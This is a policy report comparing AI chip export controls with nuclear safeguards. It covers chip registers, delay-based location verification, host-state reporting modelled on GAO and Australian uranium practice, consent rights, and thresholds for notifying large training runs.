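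Inspectors can detect nuclear material by its radiation, but an AI chip has no comparable signature. To confirm that a server contains the right chips, someone has to open it or query the chips electronically, and the chips' labels or software responses may be false.

Chips also change hands more freely than nuclear fuel. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with the researcher Jacob Feldgoise, Tavenner says each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. Most chips designed by American companies are made abroad, so American customs officers may never see them.

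Short service lives make a chip register more work to maintain. If operators replaced their accelerators every five years, a stable fleet of 100,000 would produce about 20,000 retirements a year, and each would be a chance to sell a working chip as scrap. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares controlling AI chips to controlling uranium and recommends tracking chip inventories. It classes verifying that obsolete chips are out of service as a "wicked problem", meaning an open-ended one without a purely technical fix.

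### Who would keep the register

CNAS (2025) suggested that the Bureau of Industry and Security use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of controlled AI chips. These notices would supply most of the entries for a register, but would not cover repairs or retirements.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several sales. The Bureau, the chip designers or trusted third parties could do this. If every seller kept only its own records, the trail could end at the first dishonest reseller.

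Balances at data centers would not reveal a chip that disappeared before delivery. Nuclear suppliers match shipments to receipts to catch such losses. *Output 1.3*, from Australia's safeguards office (ASNO), describes how the office records the shipper's weight for each consignment of uranium, notifies the authorities in the receiving country and gets their confirmation of receipt. For chips, the exporter could send the host government a list of serial numbers, and a missing confirmation would quickly prompt an inquiry.

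### How many chips go missing now

Without a complete register, researchers have to estimate smuggling from known cases. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is about a tenth of estimated worldwide sales of Hopper chips through 2025, although the smuggled chips may not all have been Hoppers.

Criminal indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and researchers use the number of chips in those schemes as a minimum. Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security then use statistical models to estimate the total, including undiscovered smuggling. The total depends heavily on how much smuggling is hidden. If the known cases involved 50,000 chips, the total would be 100,000 if half of all smuggling were hidden, but 500,000 if 90% were. A figure like 450,000 is therefore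 better evidence that smuggling is large than of its exact size.

Other investigators trace the routes that chips take to China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that studies illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. It also mapped the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny. Such work can identify buyers and intermediaries, which a statistical model cannot, but it does not give the total number of missing chips.

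### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A register records where a chip should be, and delay-based checks, or ping-based location verification, test whether it is roughly there. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a fresh challenge. The chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the round-trip time.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server within t milliseconds, it can be at most 100 × t kilometers away over fiber, because the signal has to travel both ways. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometers, so it cannot be in Shanghai, which is thousands of kilometers away. Network delays make the estimate less precise, but checks from several servers can narrow the area.

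A smuggler can delay a chip's reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore found these checks harder to fake than GPS, though less precise. The main weakness is that someone who extracts the chip's secret key could leave an impostor device in Singapore to answer the challenges while the chip is used elsewhere. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by physical differences in its hardware instead. The method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

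CSET compared delay-based checks with GPS, network mapping, inventory software, and inspections in person, by mail or by video. It judged only delay-based checks and physical inspections to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. CSET still recommends inspections to follow up leads, since a network fault may also cause a late reply. IAPS thought a software system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, while CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

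Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out accelerators) to use the tool if they are based outside the United States. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-center chips.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the announcement did not include a start date or specify which chips the requirement covers. Fleet Intelligence relies on attestation, a signed report from the chip about itself. Nvidia reportedly supports this only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so the older H100s in the worked example would need other checks.

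Voltgrid News, citing CSET, also reports that delay-based checks can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China, but not that it has moved to another data center in the same city. To count the chips available for one training run, an exporter needs to know which building they are in, so it would still need the operator's records or a site visit.

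Location checks also show little about how chips are used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The Center for AI Safety, which supports location checks, emphasizes that they do not reveal which models a chip trains or what data it processes. This protects customers' secrets, but it means even a perfect location system would have missed the remote customer who rented 10,000 chips and never moved them.

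### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering whether to make location checks compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Under the committee text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism on covered chips within a year of enactment. The mechanism must be able to show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chips. Options include ping-based checks and periodic on-site audits or inventories.

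Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, reasonably objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so an operator could remove evidence before an audit. A smuggler could also borrow chips to replace missing ones during a scheduled count, unless the auditors checked serial numbers.

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that the company could track its chips. Foster said they never put this in writing. Fleet Intelligence weakens the argument that new chips cannot be tracked, but it does not show that older chips can be.

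By November the act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of chip bills on December 3, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported. The act had not become law by then. The March text applies to chip exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it seems not to cover accelerators already in foreign data centers as long as they stay there.

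## Obtaining regular reports from the host state

A location check can show that a chip is in the right country. The data center's records show who rented the chip and for how long, but an exporting state will see them only if someone sends them. Nuclear supplier states also depend on reports, because nobody outside a plant can tell how much of its uranium is American. But the United States rarely used its right to ask partners for inventory figures, and some of the reports it did receive were too general to show where the material was.

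### An audit of American nuclear material abroad

The main evidence comes from GAO's 2011 audit for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The auditors read all 27 nuclear cooperation agreements then in force, analyzed the government's export database and interviewed officials at the Energy Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the State Department. They also visited four countries that held American material and interviewed officials from five partners. They did not choose these partners at random, so the interviews may not represent the rest. But the main findings do not depend on this sample, because they concern the text of the agreements and the records that American agencies could produce.

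All the agreements except the one with China and three from before 1978 required the partner to report its inventory on request, or to let the IAEA report it. But the United States regularly collected these figures from only five partners, with which it had negotiated side documents called "administrative arrangements". In a yearly process called reconciliation, the United States and each of these partners exchanged their totals for obligated material, compared them with their records of transfers and corrected the records where necessary. Energy Department and Nuclear Regulatory Commission officials told the auditors that they might not have accurate information about what the other 21 partners held.

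Even the five annual reports varied widely in detail. According to a 2010 Energy Department presentation, the report for Japan was 69 pages long, while the one for EURATOM was a single page with one cumulative total for 27 member countries. The United States exchanged figures for individual facilities with only one of the five partners.

A one-page total leaves out a lot of information. In 1995 the US government estimated that plants in Europe and Japan would separate 250 tons of US-obligated plutonium over the next 10 to 20 years, roughly 30,000 times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms. GAO concluded that the United States would be unable to identify which European countries or facilities held this material.

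American records could not fill the gap. Energy Department officials said they used the export database to estimate foreign inventories, but the staff who ran the database told the auditors not to rely on it for that. It accurately recorded what had left the United States, but nobody systematically reported to it how much uranium reactors later consumed or how much plutonium they produced. The office that brought American fuel back could account only for fuel it had scheduled for return. A longtime contractor had tried to combine the various lists and found that they could not be reconciled.

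### The search for highly enriched uranium

In 1992 Congress ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report within 90 days on the location, status and use of all the highly enriched uranium the United States had exported. The Commission estimated how much each partner should still have and asked the partners for their own figures.

The two estimates matched in 22 cases and differed in six. In another eight, the partner did not reply in time. Officials verified the location of 1,160 of the estimated 17,500 kilograms still overseas in January 1993, or less than 7%.

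The other 16,340 kilograms were unverified, but not necessarily missing. In 2011 officials believed that more than 10,000 kilograms of exported American uranium were in fuel from reactors in Germany, France and Japan, under adequate protection. But even if all the unverified uranium had been enriched to only 20%, the lowest level that counts as highly enriched, it would have contained about 130 significant quantities.

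The Commission wrote in its report that a thorough reconciliation could take several more months, if EURATOM agreed to take part. It added that "reconciliation efforts are underway" for the figures that did not match. But the Commission never issued an update, and officials told GAO that they knew of no later attempt. Much of the difficulty came from asking for decades of history at once. With annual exchanges, the agencies would have had the previous year's figures on file and only a year of changes to check.

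### The agencies' objections

GAO recommended annual reconciliations with every partner, with separate figures for each facility that held weapon-usable material. The three agencies considered this impractical and unwarranted. They argued that IAEA safeguards already tracked nuclear material effectively, including American material.

This argument is mistaken because the IAEA does not record which supplier's conditions apply to the material it checks. Its inspectors may therefore be able to confirm that no plutonium has disappeared from a plant without knowing how much of it is US-obligated. The agency also shares a country's inventory with other governments only if the parties have agreed to this. GAO added that without an inventory, the United States could not tell whether it was fully exercising its consent rights. If a partner moved US-obligated plutonium without asking, Washington might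 have no record of the move.

The agencies had a better argument about reciprocity. If the United States and Australia reported on each facility, Australia would have to cover only a few sites with American material, while the United States would have to cover hundreds with Australian material. Officials also feared that partners would demand equivalent access to American sites. GAO accepted that this could affect national security and changed its recommendations to say so.

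The dispute over cost was less conclusive, because the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission called comprehensive tracking expensive without analyzing the cost, and the auditors had not analyzed it either. Database staff said their system could already store the information. Obtaining it would have been harder, since officials would have had to negotiate new reporting terms with the partners. But the Commission conceded most of the case for tracking the most important materials when it wrote that knowing the inventory was "very important for high-consequence materials", such as separated plutonium.

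### What changed afterward

The Energy Department completed an initial inventory of American highly enriched uranium overseas and published it in June 2013, two decades after the first attempt. By June 2017 it had also begun to reconcile plutonium, which it expected to take several years. In its record of recommendations, GAO attributes the uranium inventory partly to the audit.

By September 2016 the agencies had not introduced annual facility-level reporting with the five partners or set up a central database of American material overseas. GAO closed both recommendations as not implemented. It marked its call for a baseline inventory and annual reconciliations with the other partners as implemented, which seems generous, since a single uranium inventory and an unfinished plutonium exercise do not amount to a yearly exchange of records.

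### How Australia follows its uranium

Australia has a similar legal right to information but uses it routinely. Its safeguards office confirms each delivery. Partner governments then report annually on the Australian-obligated material they hold, including what it has become after enrichment or use in a reactor. The office compares these reports with its own records and publishes totals by category and location.

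When GAO looked at the system in 2011, Australia exported about 13% of the world's uranium each year. It conducted annual reconciliations with all its partners and annually reported to Parliament on the location and disposition of all its nuclear material. American officials told GAO that Australia's reporting requirements were among the strictest.

Australia has an easier job than the United States in one respect, because it has no nuclear power plants and so holds little foreign material and has few reports to send in return. But it deals with some of the same partners, including EURATOM and Japan, and they evidently can report every year to a supplier that insists on it.

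### Choosing the terms of a report

A chip exporter that relied on a right to request reports would probably repeat the American experience. Officials have to remember to use such a right, and the host government may take an unexpected request as an accusation. Requiring reports on fixed dates avoids both problems and makes a missing report a warning sign.

Reports, like chip counts, should come more often than once a year. Nuclear fuel usually stays in a reactor for several years, so annual reports can track it reasonably well, but a training run may be over in 90 days.

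Comparing two annual nuclear inventories also gives a rough idea of how much a reactor has run, because running it consumes uranium and creates plutonium. Training leaves accelerators largely unchanged, so a list of 10,000 chips would look the same whether they had trained a frontier model, answered chatbot questions or sat switched off all year. If the exporter wants to know about training, the report has to cover use directly. A convenient unit is the chip-hour, meaning one accelerator assigned to a customer for one hour.

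National totals would not show how many chips are at each site, which affects the size of the training run a site could perform. Suppose two host states each report 100,000 H100s, but one has 2,000 in each of 50 separate data centers and the other has them all on one site. Over 90 days at 40% utilization, each small center could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The single large site could perform about 3 × 10²⁶. A one-page report of the EURATOM kind would look the same for both countries. Facility reports should also list any connected sites, because a developer may be able to spread a run across them.

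Reconciliation requires the exporter to keep good records too. Suppose its files show 20,000 chips shipped to a host state in one quarter, while the host government reports 19,300 received. If 600 were still in transit on the last day, the two governments have 100 left to explain. They can compare serial numbers while the shipping papers are still easy to find. In the 1993 exercise, by contrast, officials tried to explain discrepancies in export records that went back decades.

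The exporter also has to decide what it will report in return. The United States would at first have less to report than it did with Australian uranium, because few if any American data centers hold accelerators that are subject to another government's conditions. It would have more to report if Taiwan or the Netherlands claimed supplier rights of its own.

Facility reports would contain commercial secrets, such as customers' names and the dates of a developer's training runs. The IAEA keeps its reports confidential, so supplier states cannot use them. Australia's compromise would suit chips better. The supplier and host governments could exchange detailed reports in confidence and publish only national totals for chips and chip-hours. Researchers could then compare the totals with manufacturers' sales figures and point out large discrepancies.

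### What chip sellers report now

American chip rules already require some reports. Most of the known reporting requirements concern the sale or the buyer, and the information goes to the US government rather than to the host government.

In the five countries named in the November 2026 rule, the exemption for companies with US headquarters depends on reports. Morrison Foerster explains that the exporter, or whoever later re-exports the chips or transfers them within the country, must file these reports. A seller should know the buyer, the address and the quantity, but it often won't know which customers the data center serves six months later, so it is poorly placed to report on training. The reports also do not go to the host government, which helps explain why Malaysia had to ask Washington for a list of importers.

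The same rule should lead data centers to collect better records. To apply the new license requirement for remote access, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires them to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks for direct or indirect ownership by anyone in China or another country under a US arms embargo. An operator that complies will know its customers' parent companies, whether or not it has to report their names.

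The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or posts to users. An operator that relies on this exemption needs to know roughly what its customer is computing. Regular reports could include the same information.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended "validated end user" status to data centers. A data center that the Bureau has approved in advance can receive approved chips without a separate license for each shipment. As of August 2026, the Bureau required such a data center to have a credible plan or a track record in security, compliance with US export law and respect for human rights. The company, its parents and its subsidiaries also had to be free of ties to certain military and intelligence users. These terms help the Bureau judge an operator before the chips arrive, but they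 do not by themselves produce a record of what customers do afterward.

A January 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security set due-diligence procedures for foundries, which manufacture chips for other companies, and for the firms that package and test the chips. The rule was meant partly to improve reporting on newer customers. Such reports could alert the United States to an unfamiliar company that is having advanced chips made, long before the chips reach a data center.

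The license applications for H200-class chips going to China come closer to covering training, but they describe intentions at the time of sale. The unpublished reporting requirements for G42 and Humain may go further.

### A model report for one data center

A host government could require a quarterly report from each large data center and pass it to the supplier state. If it licenses data centers, it could make the report a condition of the license. The illustrative form below adapts nuclear practice to chips and is not a government's proposal. It covers a fictional site with 20,000 H100s over the 90 days from January 1 to March 31.

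| Field | Example entry | Value for detecting training |
|---|---|---|
| Site, operator and owner | One building, with names and address | Shows where a run took place |
| Linked data centers | None | Shows whether a run could extend to other sites |
| Chips on the last day | 20,000 H100s, with serial numbers | Limits the size of any run |
| Changes in stock | 300 failed chips retired, 300 replacements received | Indirect: reveals removals |
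| Largest cluster | 16,000 chips on one fast network | Limits how many chips could easily work together |
| Large customers | Customer A, with its parent company and country | Shows who may have trained a model |
| Chips assigned, with dates | Customer A: 12,000 chips, January 10 to March 25 | Gives the scale and length of a possible run |
| Chip-hours | Customer A: 21.6 million; other customers: 15 million; idle: 6.6 million | Gives the raw figure for training compute |
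| Declared work | Customer A: training | Separates training from serving users |
| Estimated operations | Customer A: 3.1 × 10²⁵, at 40% utilization | Allows comparison with legal thresholds |
| Electricity | Meter reading for each month | Provides a check on idle time |

The first five fields resemble a nuclear inventory. They would help the exporter find missing chips and would show the most training a site could have done, but the entries could be the same for a site that had trained nothing. Most of the evidence of a run is in the fields on customers, dates, chip-hours and declared work.

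Customer A's total follows from the compute formula. It used 12,000 chips for 75 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds, the H100's peak speed and 40% utilization gives

21,600,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

The exporter can make this estimate even if the operator leaves the last calculation blank. It would have to assume a utilization, but as with the run on 10,000 rented chips, any likely value would put the run well above 10²⁵.

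The form needs a cutoff so that operators do not have to list every small customer. The November 2026 rule provides one. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule's remote-access control applies above 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, counted across data centers that are networked to work as a unit. At most 26 customers could exceed this level at once on a site with 20,000 chips, so the list would be short. The operator should combine accounts under the same parent company, or a developer could stay below the cutoff by splitting its use across several accounts.

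Chip-hours can be balanced much as uranium is. The site had 20,000 chips for 90 days, which makes 43.2 million chip-hours, and the entries for Customer A, the other customers and idle time have to add up to that total. To conceal a run, an operator would need to record its hours under another heading. In this example, the 6.6 million idle hours would be enough for about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the AI Act's threshold. Busy accelerators use far more electricity than idle ones, so meter readings would make it harder to pass off a run as idle time. The readings would be less useful if the operator described training as chatbot service, because both keep the chips busy.

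Quarterly reports would still arrive too late for some purposes. If the operator had 30 days to file, the exporter would learn of Customer A's run at the end of April, about five weeks after it finished. The Energy Department exchanges information with some nuclear partners on individual transactions during the year, as well as annual totals. A data center could similarly send a short notice within a week of a customer first passing the cutoff. The exporter would then hear about Customer A by January 17, with more than two months of the run left.

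## Requiring consent for transfers, remote access and large training runs

Even a notice sent within a week would reach the exporting state after Customer A had started training. To learn of a run beforehand, the exporting state needs a rule that requires someone to notify it or ask its permission first. Nuclear consent rights give a supplier state this advance information, because a host state has to describe an act when it asks for permission.

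### What nuclear partners have to ask for

A host state needs US consent to retransfer American material, meaning to pass it to another country or to an unauthorized person, and the request identifies the next holder. The host state also needs consent to enrich or reprocess the material, and that request shows which plant will handle it and what it will become. The United States must approve any site for storing separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium before the material arrives, so it knows the location in advance.

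The US government publishes a notice of each approval it plans to give. One notice, from the Department of Energy (2016), concerned 210,059 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, which contained 142,000 kilograms of American uranium. The Canadian company Cameco wanted to send the hexafluoride from Ontario to the Netherlands, where URENCO would enrich it for a fee. The notice gave the material's location, the purpose of the transfer, the American mill that had supplied the uranium and the number of the original export license, which officials could use to match the request to their record of the sale.

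Requests for consent can also fill gaps in American records. The Department of Energy's 2018 notice, *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement*, covered 236 used fuel assemblies that Australia wanted to send from its OPAL research reactor to France for reprocessing. The assemblies contained 507,713 grams of low-enriched uranium and 4,427 grams of plutonium, a little over half the IAEA's significant quantity. The request gave the United States a figure, to the gram, for plutonium that its export database did not reliably cover.

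A request describes the material only at one moment. A notice in the Federal Register (2022) covered shipments of natural uranium, each containing 640 tonnes of uranium, to URENCO plants in the Netherlands and Germany. On arrival, the uranium came under the US agreement with EURATOM. At the time of GAO's audit, EURATOM's annual report gave a single total for all its member countries. The United States knew which plants would receive the uranium, but such a report would not show where it went next.

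### How the United States decides

American law calls these later approvals "subsequent arrangements", because they follow from an agreement already in force. Kerr and Nikitin describe the procedure, which has up to five steps:

1. The Secretary of Energy determines that the arrangement "will not be inimical to the common defense and security".
2. The Energy Department publishes this finding and a notice of the arrangement, then waits at least 15 days.
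3. If the State, Energy or Defense secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission thinks the arrangement might contribute significantly to proliferation, the State Department writes an assessment, normally within 60 days.
4. For certain transfers of more than 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, the Energy Secretary consults the Defense Secretary about the risk of theft and terrorism.
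5. For reprocessing, the Energy Secretary also sends Congress a report with the reasons and waits 15 days of continuous session. U.S. Code's *Title 42* applies the same rule to later transfers of more than 500 grams of the separated plutonium.

The two waiting periods can overlap. The Department of Energy (2025) published a notice about 186 spent fuel assemblies on May 8 and gave May 23 as the earliest date the arrangement could take effect. Officials may have spent much longer than that working on the request before the notice was published.

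For reprocessing at a plant that had not handled spent fuel before March 10, 1978, the secretaries of State and Energy must also judge that the reprocessing will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would get "timely warning" of a diversion, well before the host state could turn the diverted material into a bomb.

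The test compares how long it takes to notice a theft with how long it takes to build a weapon. Separated plutonium does badly because a state might turn it into weapon parts in less than the one month that the IAEA sets as its detection goal. The law still allows approval, because timely warning is the foremost consideration but not the only one. For plants that were already reprocessing before the 1978 date, the Energy Secretary only has to "attempt to ensure" timely warning.

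A chip exporter could similarly ask whether it would learn of a forbidden training run before the run finished. An operator can switch accelerators from answering chatbot questions to training without converting the hardware, so the warning time is the length of the run, and a quarterly report would often come too late.

### Asking every time, or once for 30 years

Japan made the first request under this procedure. In August 1978, the Energy Department told Congress that Japan wanted to send spent fuel to the United Kingdom for reprocessing. The United States approved, and the two countries made similar arrangements for the next ten years.

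In 1988, a revised nuclear agreement with the United States gave Japan 30 years' advance consent to send spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing. A separate 30-year consent let Japan bring the recovered plutonium home by sea. These consents greatly reduced paperwork for both governments and let Japanese power companies plan without worrying about whether the United States would approve the next shipment.

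By consenting in advance to Japan's shipments, the United States gave up the chance to see a description of each one before it left, ask questions, or refuse. It could still use Japan's detailed annual reports to find out afterward how much material Japan held. A supplier state that consents in advance loses less information when its partner reports in detail.

The policy was controversial. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, examines whether it was lawful and describes the years from 1978 to 1996 as a story of "systematic dismantling". The timely warning test is hard to apply to long consents, because officials have to judge whether the United States would detect a diversion in time even decades later, when the technology and the host government may both have changed.

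US consent for India to reprocess American-supplied fuel is tied to particular plants. The agreement between the two countries allows reprocessing only after India builds a new national facility under IAEA safeguards. An arrangement signed on July 30, 2010 sets the procedures for two such plants. It also lets US officials inspect the plants' physical protection and receive information about it. Reprocessing this fuel at any other plant would require a new arrangement between the two governments, which must go to Congress. The United States therefore knows where the fuel may be reprocessed, but it is not told about each batch.

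A partner can also give up an activity entirely, as the UAE did with enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with the United States. The United States then receives no requests for consent, but any sign of enrichment would be evidence of a breach, and no one would need to check whether a particular plant had permission.

The Indian model would suit data centers better than the Japanese one, because training happens at a site rather than along a shipping route. The Bureau of Industry and Security moved toward this model in 2024 by offering validated end user status to data centers, which it hoped would "cultivate trusted ecosystems" for advanced chips. An approved operator could serve ordinary customers without asking permission, but would have to apply again to add a site or host an unusually large training run.

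### The same rights for chips

Most nuclear consent rights have a fairly close chip equivalent. The mapping below is illustrative, and its last column covers only the main US rules.

| Nuclear right | Chip equivalent | What a request would reveal | US practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retransfer to another country | Re-export | New country, holder and number of chips | License for many destinations |
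| Transfer to an unauthorized person | Sale or lease within the host state | New holder and site | License in some host states, including Malaysia and Singapore |
| Enrichment or reprocessing | Change of use, such as from chatbot service to training | Type of work and start date | License for certain uses and customers |
| Storage at an approved site | Installation in an approved data center | Location and size of the cluster | Optional validated end user status |
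| No direct equivalent | Remote access | Customer and computing power | License for large customers from certain countries |

Consent to re-export is the easiest requirement to apply to chips, because a chip sent to another country physically leaves the host state, as uranium does. A sale within the host state is harder to notice, but American export law already covers it as a "transfer (in-country)". That term also covers a change in how the owner uses an item, even if the item doesn't move.

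Remote access has no nuclear equivalent, because uranium has to travel to the plant that processes it. When Cameco wanted URENCO to enrich its uranium, the material had to cross the Atlantic, so the United States had a retransfer to approve. Renting accelerators to a developer involves no retransfer, because the chips stay in the same place and keep the same owner.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

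In a January 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to US export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau reaffirmed this position in 2014.

The opinion fitted the Bureau's general view that an export is something the recipient receives, such as hardware, software code or controlled technology. If a foreign customer used software on an American server but could not download it, the Bureau did not consider the software exported. Similarly, a customer who rents an accelerator receives the results of a computation but not the chip.

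This left a large gap once AI developers started renting thousands of chips at a time. A Chinese company that needed a license to buy restricted accelerators could rent the same chips in Malaysia without one.

The unenforced Diffusion Rule would have narrowed the gap in some places. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, buyers in certain sales to allied countries had to certify that they would not transfer chips outside the group, even by providing cloud access. If an order exceeded 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the Bureau had to receive the certificate before the first shipment. License conditions for sales to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, require buyers to prevent unauthorized remote access but do not cover chips rented in other countries.

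### The November 2026 rule

The remote-access control that took effect on November 19, 2026 is the nearest thing in US chip rules to a consent right over use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the control's purpose as aligning the rules for remote access with those for physical shipments. An executive order substituted "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence" in such documents. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

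The rule controls the chips that a data center rents out. It does not redefine renting as an export, so part of the 2009 opinion still applies. An exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of computing power to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo.

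In US export law, "knowledge" of a fact includes being aware that it is highly probable. The government can infer this awareness from evidence that a seller deliberately avoided the facts, so a chip exporter can't protect itself by not asking who a data center's customers are. But an exporter may lack the required knowledge if it asks, gets a plausible lie and has no reason to doubt the answer.

The license requirement can also begin after the sale. If a data center bought its accelerators for local customers and later wants to rent a large number to a Chinese company, the owner or operator has to apply for a license. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule has no *de minimis* exception, which in other cases exempts foreign-made products with only a small share of American parts. Putting an accelerator in a foreign-made server therefore does not exempt it. This resembles the nuclear practice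 of keeping conditions on American uranium after a plant mixes it with other uranium, but the chip rule does not cover the models that the accelerators train.

Data centers that served such customers before publication have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the Bureau's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements could be challenged.

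The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will review applications case by case. If it refused everyone, data centers would have little reason to apply, and the Bureau would learn less about who wanted the chips. A consent right therefore informs the government only if applicants think they have a fair chance of approval.

### How much training the threshold allows

The rule applies above 12,000,000 TPP. Dividing by 16 gives the speed for 16-bit operations:

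12,000,000 ÷ 16 × 10¹² = 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

This equals about 760 H100s. Over 90 days at 40% utilization, they could perform

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

With 8-bit numbers, which H100s process twice as fast, the total could be about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Both figures are below the thresholds in current laws on large models. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, while California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶.

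| Threshold | Operations | H100s needed for a 90-day run | Time needed by 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule | 2.3 × 10²⁴ in 90 days | 760 | 90 days |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 3,250 | About 13 months |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | 32,500 | More than 10 years |

The laws on AI models base their thresholds on the number of operations in a training run, while the export rule bases its threshold on the speed of the chips. The export rule doesn't limit training time, so a customer who stayed just below 12,000,000 TPP could exceed the EU threshold by training for over a year, though the model might be out of date by the end.

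A customer could also try to stay below the threshold by dividing its chips among several data centers. But the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Five linked sites with 700 H100s each would count as 3,500 chips, well above the threshold. Five unlinked sites might each fall below it, but they would be much less useful for a single training run.

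Because the rule depends on nationality, it would cover the run on 10,000 rented chips only for some developers. The data center would need a license before giving access to a developer with a Chinese parent company. It would not need one for a developer from India or France, and the exporting state might still not learn of the run.

### Advance notice of a training run

An exporting state could close this gap by asking for notice of any sufficiently large training run on the chips it exports, whoever the developer is. The EU's AI Act and the Diffusion Rule are partial precedents. The AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission once they know that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, but this duty applies to models for the EU market, and the information does not go to the state that exported the chips. According to the legal news site JD Supra, sellers using one of the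 Diffusion Rule's license exceptions had to notify the Bureau before any shipment with computing power of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s.

The following design is an illustration and does not come from a government.

| Element | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | One customer plans to use at least 7 million H100-hours, or the equivalent, for a training run |
| Applicant | The data center operator, through the host government |
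| Contents | Developer and parent company, sites, chip types and numbers, dates, number format, estimated operations, and who will receive the model |
| Deadline | 30 days before the start, with changes reported within a week |
| Response | The run may start unless the exporting state objects within 15 days |

Seven million H100-hours at 40% utilization is about 10²⁵ operations. For other accelerators, the operator can multiply the chips' total TPP by the number of hours:

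C ≈ TPP × hours × 9 × 10¹³

The constant converts 16-bit TPP to operations per hour at 40% utilization. The trigger is then about 1.1 × 10¹¹ TPP-hours, whichever chips the developer uses. The run on 10,000 H100s used 21.6 million chip-hours, about three times the trigger. The exporting state could halve the trigger for 8-bit training, because it needs about half the chip-hours for the same number of operations.

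Chip-hours make a better trigger than estimated operations because the operator has to reserve and bill for them. A developer could claim that it expected low utilization, but claiming that it had reserved fewer chips would be harder. The count should cover all the developer's affiliates and all the sites in the run. It should also continue across interruptions and restarts, so that a developer can't present one long run as several short ones.

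The operator should file the notice because it holds the exported chips and is subject to the host state's law. The developer may be in a third country, beyond the reach of both governments. But only the developer knows some of the notice's contents, such as the number format, so the rental contract would have to require the developer to provide them.

Such a notice would give an exporter all five facts it wants to know about a run. The details would be planned and may change, so the operator's next quarterly report should include the actual dates and chip-hours. Customer A's run began on January 10. The exporting state would have learned of it by December 11, instead of on January 17 or at the end of April.

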